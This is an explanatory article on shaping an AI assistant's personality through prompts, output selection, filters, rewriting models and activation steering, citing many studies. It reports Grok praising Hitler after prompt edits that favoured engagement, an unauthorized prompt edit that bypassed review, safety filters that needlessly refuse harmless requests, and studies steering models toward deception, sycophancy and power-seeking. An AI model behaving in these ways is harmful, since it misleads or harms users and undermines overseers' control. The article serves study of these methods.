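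A low rate outside the field is partly to be expected, since a lawyer talking about sport need not sound like a lawyer. The researchers checked the activations to see whether the role was still present but not showing in the text. They subtracted the activations under the default prompt from those under the role prompt, separately for questions inside and outside the field. For the same role, the two differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79 in Qwen, compared with 0.37 for different roles. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.) The prompt had changed the model's internal state even where the text showed little sign of the role.

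A developer with only text access will overestimate how widely a persona applies if they test it just on its own subject. If the support company describes its assistant as an experienced account manager, it should also test complaints, small talk and questions about unrelated products. The success rates are approximate. One author checked the judge on 50 pairs of Qwen answers and agreed with it 78 percent of the time.

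### How long a prompted personality lasts

The same study ran 18 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Between the first five turns and the last five, average role expression under a prompt fell modestly, by 8 percent for Qwen (2.37 to 2.19) and 14 percent for Llama (2.44 to 2.11). Earlier work that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite found that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, and observer ratings in *Stable Personas* fell much further between turns 6 and 18. These studies used different personas and scales, so they don't establish a general number of turns after which a prompt stops working.

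In a harder test, Liu and colleagues gave the model one system instruction, such as to be dismissive, and then inserted 8,000, 16,000 or 24,000 tokens of earlier assistant text in the opposite style. The model then had a conversation of up to 24 turns, and a judge rated how well the requested style persisted, from 1 to 10. The table gives each model's score with the prompt, followed by its score without the prompt. The averages are calculated from the scores for all six styles.

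| Requested style | Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, 24,000 tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 8,000 tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 24,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 8.76 / 7.66 | 8.70 / 7.72 | 9.19 / 9.04 | 9.06 / 8.96 |
| Anxious | 6.11 / 5.88 | 6.46 / 6.12 | 5.59 / 4.96 | 4.88 / 4.69 |
| Dismissive | 7.62 / 1.00 | 8.45 / 1.03 | 1.61 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Average of six styles | 7.80 / 6.23 | 7.91 / 6.15 | 7.11 / 6.78 | 6.79 / 6.69 |

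On Llama, the prompt kept its effect at every length and outlasted both methods that Liu and colleagues applied inside the model. On Qwen3, its average advantage shrank from 0.33 to 0.11 points, and at 24,000 tokens both internal methods had higher averages. The dismissive style accounts for most of the difference between the two models. Llama followed that instruction throughout, which lowered the judged quality of the conversation from 8.7 without the prompt to 5.4, while Qwen3 had stopped following it entirely by 24,000 tokens.

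Qwen3's prompted warmth score of 9.06 is weak evidence that the prompt's effect lasts, because the model scored 8.96 with no instruction. A prompt for a trait the model already has can seem durable because the model would show the trait anyway. Candour towards a mistaken customer may go against an assistant's habits, so the support company should expect it to fade sooner than warmth.

Llama 3.1 8B held its style in this experiment but lost some of its occupational role over 30 turns in the other. This may be because a style applies to every sentence, while a role has to come through in the topics the model discusses, but neither study tested that explanation. A company can check whether its own persona holds by scoring replies at turn 1 and turn 30 of realistic conversations. It needs a separate test for customers who deliberately try to break the persona.

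### Effects on accuracy and safety

A personality prompt can change what a model gets right as well as how it sounds. *Psychometric Personality Shaping* compared scores on standard benchmarks under its adjective prompts with scores under a neutral system prompt. The benchmarks included MMLU, which covers many academic subjects; TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common false beliefs; and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement.

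Prompts for low conscientiousness did the most damage, lowering the scores of GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick by 20 to 40 percentage points on safety tasks and substantially on MMLU. High extraversion, which a company might well choose for a cheerful assistant, lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3. High conscientiousness raised scores on questions about duties by 3.5 points in GPT-4.1 and 6.9 in Llama 3, but lowered them slightly in Llama 4.

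The researchers also prompted for low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism together. Scores on everyday moral questions dropped by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3, while MMLU scores fell by less than 3. They interpret this as evidence that personality affects safety largely independently of ability. But the small MMLU drop is hard to reconcile with the large MMLU losses under low conscientiousness alone, since the combined prompt also asked for it.

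Some of these losses may simply reflect the model following its instructions. The prompt told it to answer in a way that matched the description, and the description for low conscientiousness included "extremely negligent" and "extremely careless". The researchers raise a related possibility, that the model underperforms without having lost any competence. A customer still receives a wrong answer in that case, but removing the prompt should restore the accuracy. The study also used a single prompt template, and the researchers warn that small changes in wording can affect the results.

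Milder personas had smaller effects in Liu and colleagues' check on Qwen3. On 200 school mathematics problems, accuracy was 97 percent without a persona, 96 percent with a warm one, 93.5 percent with an anxious one and 91 percent with a curt one. On 500 MMLU questions, accuracy was 76.8 percent without a persona, 77.2 percent with a warm one, 71.8 percent with a formal one and 70.6 percent with an anxious one. With samples of this size, differences of up to about five points on MMLU could be chance. The result for the warm prompt is reassuring for the support company, but these tests don't measure whether a warm assistant still corrects a mistaken customer.

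### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Twice in 2025, changes to its instructions altered its public behaviour within hours.

The first change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation that an unauthorized edit to the prompt "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The edit had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI quickly disabled the edit and promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

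In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's timeline, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed undesired replies the next morning. It attributed the behaviour to code upstream of the bot and said, "This is independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok" (quoted in Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*).

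xAI then removed and changed instructions to find which ones were responsible. Its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, names three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". None of them asked for antisemitism. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings, including hate speech, users had already expressed in the thread.

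xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of its model, and the two explanations are compatible. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed out in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that developers first train such models on unfiltered online data. The instructions could bring out extremist text because the weights already made that text possible.

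Changes to Grok's system prompt clearly shifted its politics, though not uniformly in the direction Elon Musk wanted. New York Times reporters applied Grok's past system prompts through xAI's API and asked 41 political questions under each. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, which asked for "politically incorrect" answers, it named the left. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports. A version for businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

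### Speed, legibility and reversal

Editing a prompt is one of the few methods that could have changed Grok for every user overnight, and a support company would value the same speed when it finds a fault in its assistant. Mistakes and unauthorized edits reach users just as quickly, so a prompt needs the same review and testing as any other software release.

Anyone can read a system prompt, which is an advantage over a change to billions of weights. But readers need to see all the text that enters the model. xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May, yet Willison found that the published history was missing the first of the three lines that xAI blamed in July. He noted that xAI was updating that history by hand. Even the complete text shows only what the developer asked for, as was the case with those three lines.

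Deleting a line from the prompt restores the old input for every new conversation. In a conversation already under way, the earlier replies stay in the context and continue to influence the model, so starting a new conversation is a more dependable way to switch styles. Liu and colleagues had users ask Qwen3 to change style partway through a conversation, then measured the margin by which a judge scored the new style above the old. For changes from dismissive to anxious in 16-turn conversations, the margin was 1.55 with the original system prompt still in place and 4.17 after the researchers added a new instruction. For changes from anxious to dismissive in 24-turn conversations, the margins were −0.55 and −0.86, so the old style still dominated despite the new instruction.

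A model's published replies can also resurface through web search. After xAI withdrew the July instructions, its newer model Grok 4 searched the web when users asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI responded by editing the prompt again, and Willison quotes part of the new text: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

A system prompt guarantees only that certain words are in the model's input. The developer still has to measure how often the replies match the intended personality, for each model and conversation length. xAI ran experiments to identify the three lines only after Grok had been posting for hours with them in its prompt. It could have run the same kind of experiments before the update.

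## What can be guaranteed by selecting or rewriting outputs?

The support company can also control the assistant's replies after the model writes them, by blocking, selecting or rewriting drafts. This needs only text access and, unlike a prompt, can guarantee that every reply the company delivers follows certain rules.

### Rules that a program can check exactly

Suppose the support company bans the word "unlimited" and caps replies at 120 words. A few lines of code can check without error whether a draft obeys both rules. If a draft fails, the software requests another, and after three failures it sends a fixed message the company wrote in advance. Every message a customer receives is therefore either a draft that passed the check or the fixed message. This guarantee holds by construction, even when a user tries to make the assistant say the word.

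A developer who can change token probabilities before each token is sampled can enforce the ban by setting to zero the probability of any token that would complete the word. The software has to track the preceding text as well as the current token, because a word can span several tokens.

A ban on the word "unlimited" still allows "as many users as you like". A length limit can do harm if the software enforces it by cutting text. For example, "Basic suits small teams, but yours needs the larger plan" becomes misleading if it is cut after "teams".

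Warmth has no such exact test, so a rule about warmth has to rely on a judge model and is only as dependable as that judge.

Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, measured how often such judges agree with people about role-play. Annotators compared pairs of replies written for the same character and conversation. On pairs that tested whether a reply kept to the character's persona and tone, GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The best general-purpose reward model, a model trained on human preferences to score replies, reached 70 percent. RoleRM, a reward model the researchers trained on people's rankings of role-play replies, reached 80 percent. These percentages imply a test of only about 71 pairs, so GPT-5 and the best general model differ by about three pairs. RoleRM also had an advantage because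 its training rankings used the same criteria as the test.

According to *CPO* (2025), a study of training for role-play, the same reply may score 0.8 in one evaluation and 0.7 or 0.9 in another. The ranking of two drafts of similar quality therefore depends partly on chance.

### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the software samples n replies to the same message from the model, scores each one and sends the highest-scoring one. If 10 percent of a model's replies are in character, the chance that at least one of n independent replies is in character is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 57 percent for n = 8 and 97 percent for n = 32.

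Selection can't do much if the model rarely replies in character. If only one reply in a thousand is in character, a set of 32 drafts will include one such reply about 3 percent of the time. Selection therefore works well alongside a system prompt. If a prompt raises the share of in-character replies from 10 to 30 percent, a set of eight drafts will include at least one 94 percent of the time.

Selection also keeps the replies fairly close to what the original model would have written. Researchers measure this distance with the KL divergence. For each reply, they take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, and then average over the selected replies. The unit is the nat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for best-of-n

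KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The limit is about 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 2.5 nats for n = 32. This means that selection makes the chosen replies at most 3.3 times more likely for n = 8 and 12 times more likely for n = 32, on a geometric average. The bound holds for every prompt and for any scorer that never gives two different replies the same score, even if its scores are inaccurate. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound with a different method.

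Earlier papers had treated the formula as the exact distance. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a model that has two equally likely replies, one better than the other. As n grows, selection returns the better reply almost every time. The distance never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), but the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every individual reply is very unlikely, as is usual for long texts.

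A small distance suggests that the model has kept most of its abilities, but it doesn't show that the chosen replies are any warmer. Beirami and colleagues also proved a limit on the improvement. When the scorer is the judge, the best of n drafts beats a single ordinary reply at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because all n + 1 replies come from the same model and each is equally likely to be the best. The limit is 89 percent for n = 8 and 97 percent for n = 32, so four times as many drafts raise it by only about eight percentage points.

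### When the scorer is wrong

The 97 percent figure is the chance that at least one of the 32 drafts is in character. Which draft the customer receives depends on the scorer. Suppose the scorer accepts 90 percent of in-character drafts and wrongly accepts 10 percent of the others. Of 1,000 drafts, 100 are in character and 900 are not, and the scorer accepts 90 from each group. If the software sends any accepted draft, the customer gets an in-character reply only half the time. Generating more drafts makes it more likely that at least one will pass, but the share of accepted drafts that are in character stays at one half.

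Choosing the highest-scoring draft can give worse replies as the number of drafts grows, because a larger set is more likely to include one that the scorer overrates. A scorer that treats exclamation marks as warmth would pick whichever of 32 drafts had the most. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this effect on school mathematics problems, which have checkable answers. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters selected replies from three small language models. As the number of drafts increased, the selected replies' scores kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell.

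Schweisthal and colleagues also developed a way to choose n using only text access. The company needs a log of ordinary replies with a measured outcome for each, such as the customer's rating. It then draws fresh replies to the same messages and checks how each logged reply's score ranks among them. If a share F of the fresh replies score lower, best-of-n would make the logged reply about n × Fⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, so its outcome is weighted by that factor. For n = 8, a reply that beats 90 percent of the others gets a weight of 3.8, and one that beats half of them gets 0.06. The company uses the weighted outcomes, with a correction that reduces noise, to estimate how well each n would have done.

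The safer of the two selection rules uses more than one draft only if the lower end of a confidence interval shows an improvement. With enough logged data, best-of-n with the chosen n is on average at least as good as the original model, with a probability the company sets, such as 95 percent. Individual customers may still receive worse replies than before. The estimates are also less precise for large n, because the log contains few of the replies that best-of-n would choose.

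Another approach is to change the selection method. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged methods by how often their replies win comparisons with other replies. They found that ordinary best-of-n can still be exploited in this way, and proposed a variant that provably eliminates the problem under that measure.

### Filters

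A filter checks one draft and blocks it if it fails. Suppose 5 percent of the assistant's replies hide a product's limits, and the filter misses 10 percent of these and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest.

| Of 1,000 replies | Blocked | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bad | 45 | 5 |
| 950 good | 19 | 931 |
| Total | 64 | 936 |

The filter blocks 6.4 percent of all replies, and 30 percent of those are good. About 0.5 percent of delivered replies are bad, down from 5 percent without the filter.

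These results depend on the mix of questions. Some customers may ask a question that the model answers badly nine times in ten. Out of 1,000 replies to that question, a filter with the same error rates would let through 90 of the 900 bad ones and 98 of the 100 good ones, so 48 percent of the delivered answers would be bad.

A false-alarm rate of 2 percent may also be optimistic. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *AlignBeam*, tested LlamaGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content, with the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. With LlamaGuard checking the replies, the system refused 99.4 percent of one set of harmful prompts. It also refused 35 and 39 percent of the prompts in two harmless sets, up from 11 and 10 percent without the filter. Researchers use these harmless sets to look for needless refusals, so the rate for ordinary customers would probably be lower. The figures concern safety,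 which has clearer written standards than warmth.

### Rewriting models

A rewriting model takes the customer's question and the original reply and writes a new version. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained such models with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They collected questions with answers from several open models and had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators correct the answers. They trained each rewriter first to copy answers unchanged, then to turn the original answers into the corrected ones.

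A single trained rewriter can work with many models because it reads only text. The researchers tested theirs on 11, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The 7-billion-parameter version improved empathy, the measure closest to warmth, by 27.7 percent for GPT-4 and by 82.5 percent on average. But Llama 2 70B's helpfulness fell by 6.6 percent on one set of questions, and GPT-4's reliability on questions about common false beliefs fell by 1.2 percent.

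Matching a particular person's style is harder than improving replies in general. *Small Is Enough* (2026) describes InMyStyle, a system that runs on the user's computer and rewrites AI-edited paragraphs to sound more like that user. Judge models rated the results less AI-like than the inputs, and small rewriters preserved the content about as well as one with 7 billion parameters. The evidence that the system recovered the user's personal style was weaker. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also uses rewriting to personalise black-box models.

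If μ(y′ | y, x) is the probability that the rewriter turns reply y into y′, the customer receives y′ with probability

p_new(y′ | x) = Σ μ(y′ | y, x) × p(y | x), summed over all replies y.

A rewriter can produce a reply that the original model would never have written, so it can supply a manner that selection would never find. However, the KL bound for best-of-n no longer applies. While making an answer warmer, a rewriter could change "up to five users" to "up to fifteen". It could also put back a banned word, so any exact check has to run after the rewriting.

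### Combining the probabilities of two models

Some methods use a second model to change the reply while the first is writing it. In proxy-tuning, introduced by Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, a developer fine-tunes a small model and applies the resulting change to a large one. At each step, the software adds up the logits for every token in the vocabulary:

new logit = large model + (small tuned model − small untuned model).

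Suppose a large model's answer to the customer with a team of twelve can begin with "Great" or "Unfortunately", which have logits of 3 and 1. "Great" then has a probability of 88 percent. If tuning lowered the small model's logit for "Great" by 1 and raised its logit for "Unfortunately" by 2, adding those changes to the large model's logits gives 2 and 3, and "Unfortunately" now has a probability of 73 percent.

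Liu, Han and colleagues applied this method to the pretrained Llama 2 70B, using two 7-billion-parameter models. The 70B model's win rate on open-ended instructions rose from 3.7 to 88.0 percent, close to the 90.4 percent of the fully tuned 70B model. Its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 9.6 to 32.0 percent, well below the tuned model's 51.8 percent. The tokens that gained the most probability were largely stylistic, such as those in "It's important to", which suggests that the method is better at changing a model's manner than its ability.

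*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) intervenes less often. The large model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A small chat model then supplies the next word, and the large model continues. The small model writes about 10 percent of the text. Across 11 tests, the pretrained Llama 2 70B averaged 57.9 with this method, compared with 56.7 for its fully tuned version. Gemma 2 27B averaged 70.3, below its tuned version's 74.4.

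*Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to personality without a second model. The method compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without each attribute in a character profile. It then favours tokens that the attributes make more likely, giving more weight to the attributes that matter most in the current situation. A profile with five attributes needs six calculations for every token.

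All three methods need more than text access. Proxy-tuning and the persona method need the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step, and control over how the next token is chosen. Nudging needs only the top token's probability, but the model must be able to continue a partly written reply. When Liu, Han and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, the API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partial reply, so they could test only multiple-choice questions with one-token answers. Accuracy on these rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. Because some newer closed models no longer return token probabilities, these methods now mainly suit open-weight models.

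The original version of proxy-tuning also requires models that share a vocabulary, but newer methods do not. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines predictions byte by byte, and used two small OLMo 2 models to improve the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Chawla and colleagues' AlignBeam translates one model's likely tokens into the other's vocabulary. Across five models, it raised the average refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 38.1 to 91.5 percent. On Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all of the gain came from the first three tokens of the reply. However, refusals on one set of harmless requests rose from 5.6 to 40.0 percent.

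Methods that add finite amounts to the logits can make a flattering reply much rarer, but they never bring a token's probability to exactly zero. Only an exact ban on particular tokens rules anything out.

### Cost, delay and streaming

Most chat services stream a reply, showing each word as the model produces it. If the support assistant writes 50 tokens a second, a 200-token reply takes four seconds, but the customer can start reading almost at once. Any method that needs the whole reply before showing it makes the customer wait at least four seconds.

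| Method | Extra work | When the customer can start reading |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Seven more drafts and eight scores | After the software has scored every draft |
| Filter on whole replies | One check, and a new draft after each block | After the check |
| Aligner | A second model writes the reply again | When the rewriter starts writing |
| Proxy-tuning | Two small models run at every token | Almost at once |
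| Nudging | About 15 percent more running time, if the software stores earlier calculations | Almost at once |
| AlignBeam, one draft | About twice the computation | Almost at once |
| AlignBeam, three drafts and a judge | About five times the computation | After the judge chooses |

Best-of-8 generates about eight times as much text as a single draft, but it need not take eight times as long because the drafts can run in parallel. Proxy-tuning can be slow in practice. On 100 mathematics problems, Fei and colleagues measured 5,330 seconds for proxy-tuning and 286 seconds for Nudging. Both ran through API calls without stored calculations.

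Software can still enforce some exact rules while streaming a reply. It can stop at a length limit, hold back a few characters until they can no longer form a banned word, or add a required sentence at the end. Judging candour is harder because the judge has only part of the reply. "Basic is our most popular plan" may look misleading until the next sentence explains that the plan is too small for the customer's team. If that explanation never comes, the customer has already read the misleading sentence by the time the judge can tell.

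A compromise is to check one sentence at a time. In Lou, Ji and colleagues' *Stream Aligner* (2025), a small model corrects each sentence, and the large model continues from the corrected text. A corrector with 2 billion parameters improved Llama 2 70B's helpfulness by up to 41.2 percent and its harmlessness by up to 36.0 percent. After many rounds of correction, helpfulness began to fall because the replies had become too wordy.

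## How much does access to activations add?

The support company can't access the activations of its rented model, so suppose it downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters and runs it on its own machines.

### From two averages to a steering vector

To build a steering vector for candour, the company needs one set of candid replies and one set of flattering ones. It can get both from the model by asking the same questions under opposite system prompts. The software then runs the replies through the model, records the activations at one layer, and averages them over each reply's tokens. The steering vector v is the difference between the averages of the two sets:

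v = (mean activation over candid replies) − (mean activation over flattering replies).

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this formula to 53 traits, with 40 questions for each.

If both sets answer the same questions, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, such as the topic. It keeps every consistent difference, including unintended ones. If the candid replies tend to be shorter, adding v may also make the model's replies shorter.

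Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. If activations average (3, 1) for the candid replies and (1, 2) for the flattering ones, then v is (2, −1). During generation, the software adds αv to each activation h. With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (2, 1.5).

The later layers then process the changed activation, largely by taking weighted sums. A sum with weights w changes from w·h to w·h + α(w·v), so doubling α doubles the change. Those layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the effect on the reply is roughly proportional to α only when α is small.

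The method assumes that a trait corresponds to a direction in the activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats these directions as a useful summary of what the model represents, but not as a complete account of the mechanism.

### Steering as a change to a bias

Researchers usually say that steering leaves the weights unchanged, but this is partly a convention. Many steps inside a model compute Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. Training sets both. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that adding a steering vector to the result is the same as changing the bias:

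Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv).

The company could therefore add αv to b once, save the file, and get the same behaviour from ordinary software. If the model has no bias at that point, the company would have to add one. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes that the matrix W cannot absorb a constant offset, but can absorb steering that removes a direction d from the activations. In that case W − ddᵀW replaces W.

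The equivalence holds only when the software adds the same vector at every token, so it fails if the strength varies from token to token or if the software steers the reply but not the customer's question. Keeping the vector separate also lets the company change α for each conversation or set it to zero.

A steering vector adds the same αv whatever the text says, while a LoRA adapter, a small trainable change to the weights, adds BAh, where B and A are narrow matrices. The adapter's effect depends on h, so training can make the model blunt about plan limits and gentle about complaints. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a steering vector has 4,096 numbers, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 65,536, and a full update with biases has about 16.8 million.

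Xu, Wu and colleagues tested how much a developer loses by using only a vector instead of changing the weights. On a classification task about psychopathic tendencies, the unmodified Gemma 2 9B scored 50 percent, and a mean-difference vector raised this only to 53 percent. Vectors trained with gradients reached 97 to 99 percent, and changes to the weights of one layer reached 100 percent. On open-ended questions about seeking power, which a judge model scored from 0 to 4, the best trained vector reached 3.62 and the best weight change 3.59. For these traits, a single vector therefore worked about as well as changing the weights, but taking the difference of two averages was a poor way to find that vector.

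### Personality Activation Search

Zhu and colleagues' Personality Activation Search (PAS) fits steering vectors to one person's answers on a 120-item questionnaire. It applies these vectors to attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within each layer.

1. The software turns statements from the questionnaire into questions about whether the model agrees, pairs them with the answer "Yes" or "No", and records the activations of every head.
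2. For each head, it trains a probe, a small classifier that tries to separate the positive examples from the negative ones using only that head's activations. It trains on 60 percent of the examples and checks accuracy on the rest.
3. It keeps the heads with the most accurate probes and uses the direction each probe has learned as the steering vector for that head.
4. It searches strengths between 0 and 10 for the one that brings the model's answers closest to the person's.

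Zhu and colleagues compared PAS with few-shot examples, P²'s written personality descriptions, and PPO and DPO training. They tested how well each method predicted 300 people's answers on the longer questionnaire. The scores below are the average distance between predicted and actual answers for each trait, added up across the five traits, so lower is better.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
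|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | 4.41 | 4.74 | Not tested |
| Few-shot examples | 5.96 | 5.21 | 4.42 |
| P² | 7.03 | 7.12 | 7.71 |
| DPO | 7.45 | 7.21 | Not tested |
| PPO | 7.62 | 7.54 | Not tested |

Dividing by five gives the average distance per answer. On Llama 3 8B, the average distance was 0.88 points for PAS, 1.19 for few-shot examples and 1.49 for DPO. PAS made the 8B model about as accurate as GPT-4o with examples in its prompt.

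PPO and DPO change the weights, yet they did worse than putting examples in the prompt, probably because they had too little data. Zhu and colleagues estimate that aligning a model such as Llama 2 usually takes about 3 million sentences, and here each person supplied 120 answers. A method that fits a few directions and one strength can make better use of 120 answers than one that adjusts billions of weights. PAS also took about a sixth as long as PPO.

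The advantage was smaller in ordinary conversation. Zhu and colleagues had human evaluators fill in the questionnaire, steered Llama 3 70B to match them, and showed them answers to 300 general questions. The evaluators preferred the steered model's answers 38 percent of the time and the original model's 31 percent of the time, and rated the other 31 percent as ties.

### Broad traits and exact wording

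A support assistant has to write its own answers rather than choose from fixed ones, as in a questionnaire. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark of 7,560 samples that tests control of free text at three levels of detail. For a trait such as autonomy, at the broadest level the reply only has to favour independence. At the middle level, it has to do so in a specified manner, such as presenting decisions as the speaker's own. At the most detailed level, it has to use particular wording, such as the term "self-authored".

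The researchers compared prompts with steering on three models. They built some steering vectors from mean differences and used a method called RePS to train others on pairs of matching and non-matching answers. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 4 on the target concept, on following the user's instruction and on fluency. The table gives the harmonic mean of these three scores on the personality tasks, which is low if any one of the scores is low.

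| Model and method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, prompt with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, mean-difference vector | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained vector | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, prompt with three examples | 3.15 | 3.46 | 3.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, mean-difference vector | 2.78 | 3.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained vector | 2.70 | 3.16 | 0.71 |
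| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt with three examples | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mean-difference vector | 2.58 | 2.99 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained vector | 2.97 | 3.29 | 0.86 |

On Gemma, the mean-difference vector tied with the prompt on broad traits. The vector expressed the trait more strongly, with a concept score of 3.16 against 2.71, but its lower scores on instruction following and fluency offset that advantage. On Qwen and Llama, the prompt scored higher at every level.

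Mean-difference vectors failed to produce exact wording. Gemma scored 0.05 with the vector and 0.06 with no intervention. This is probably because a required term has to appear at one place in the reply, while the vector pushes every token in the same direction. A support company rarely needs steering for this, because it can ask for the exact phrase in the prompt and check for it with a few lines of code.

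The benchmark covers single replies and one concept at a time. Xu, Xu and colleagues also chose each vector's strength using a small validation set, and they don't claim that their tuning was optimal.

### Stronger steering and less relevant replies

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested a wider range of targets. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they built a mean-difference vector at layer 15 from 200 examples. GPT-4.1 then scored the replies from 0 to 100.

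| Type of behaviour | Trait score with steering | Trait score with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the facts a character needs. For example, a vector can make a reply sound more earnest but doesn't add details from Curie's biography. They steered at only one layer of one model, so other layers might work better for characters.

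The small lead on personality traits came with large losses in relevance and coherence. Across all trials, steered replies scored 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted baselines, Llama 3.1 8B and a GPT-4 model. They scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. An assistant steered this way might answer the question about a team of twelve with a candid speech that never mentions the plan. These averages include all 50 behaviours, so the losses could be smaller when steering a single personality trait at a well-chosen strength.

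As the vector's strength increased, trait scores rose, peaked, and then fell, while relevance and coherence declined throughout. The barely readable answer about vaccines in Maiya and colleagues' comparison of steering with training is an example of this damage.

Xu, Wu and colleagues offer an explanation for this curve. During training, a model's activations stay within a limited region, and later layers learn to handle that region. A small push changes the trait while keeping the activation close to it. A large push moves the activation to places where the later layers no longer work properly. They model the log-odds of expressing the trait as

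log-odds = (β + kα) × D(α) + c.

Here β and c describe the unsteered model, and k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the trait. D is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the activation leaves the familiar region. If β and c are 0, k is 1, and D is 1/(1 + α²/4), the probability of the trait is 69 percent at a steering strength α of 1, 73 percent at 2, and 62 percent at 8. Text quality depends only on D, so it declines as soon as α rises above 0.

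The formula fit measurements from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But it has nine adjustable numbers, so the close fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation behind it. Scaling up LoRA adapters and direct weight changes produced the same pattern, so losing quality at high strength isn't specific to steering.

### Learning a vector from a successful prompt

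Prompts also act through activations, so a developer can measure what a good prompt does inside the model and try to reproduce it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same reply through a model with and without a personality prompt and took the difference between the activations. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector shifts them equally at every token.

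They therefore trained a steering method that sets its strength separately for each token:

h ← h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × z.

The vector z gives the steering direction, and w and b determine how strongly to steer based on the activation h. If w·h + b is negative, the activation at that token is unchanged. Training adjusts z, w and b until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The training data contain only replies in which the prompt succeeded and the text was coherent.

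Heyman and Vandeputte tested the method on three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They adjusted each steering method until the replies it produced were as coherent as those from prompting, then compared trait scores.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
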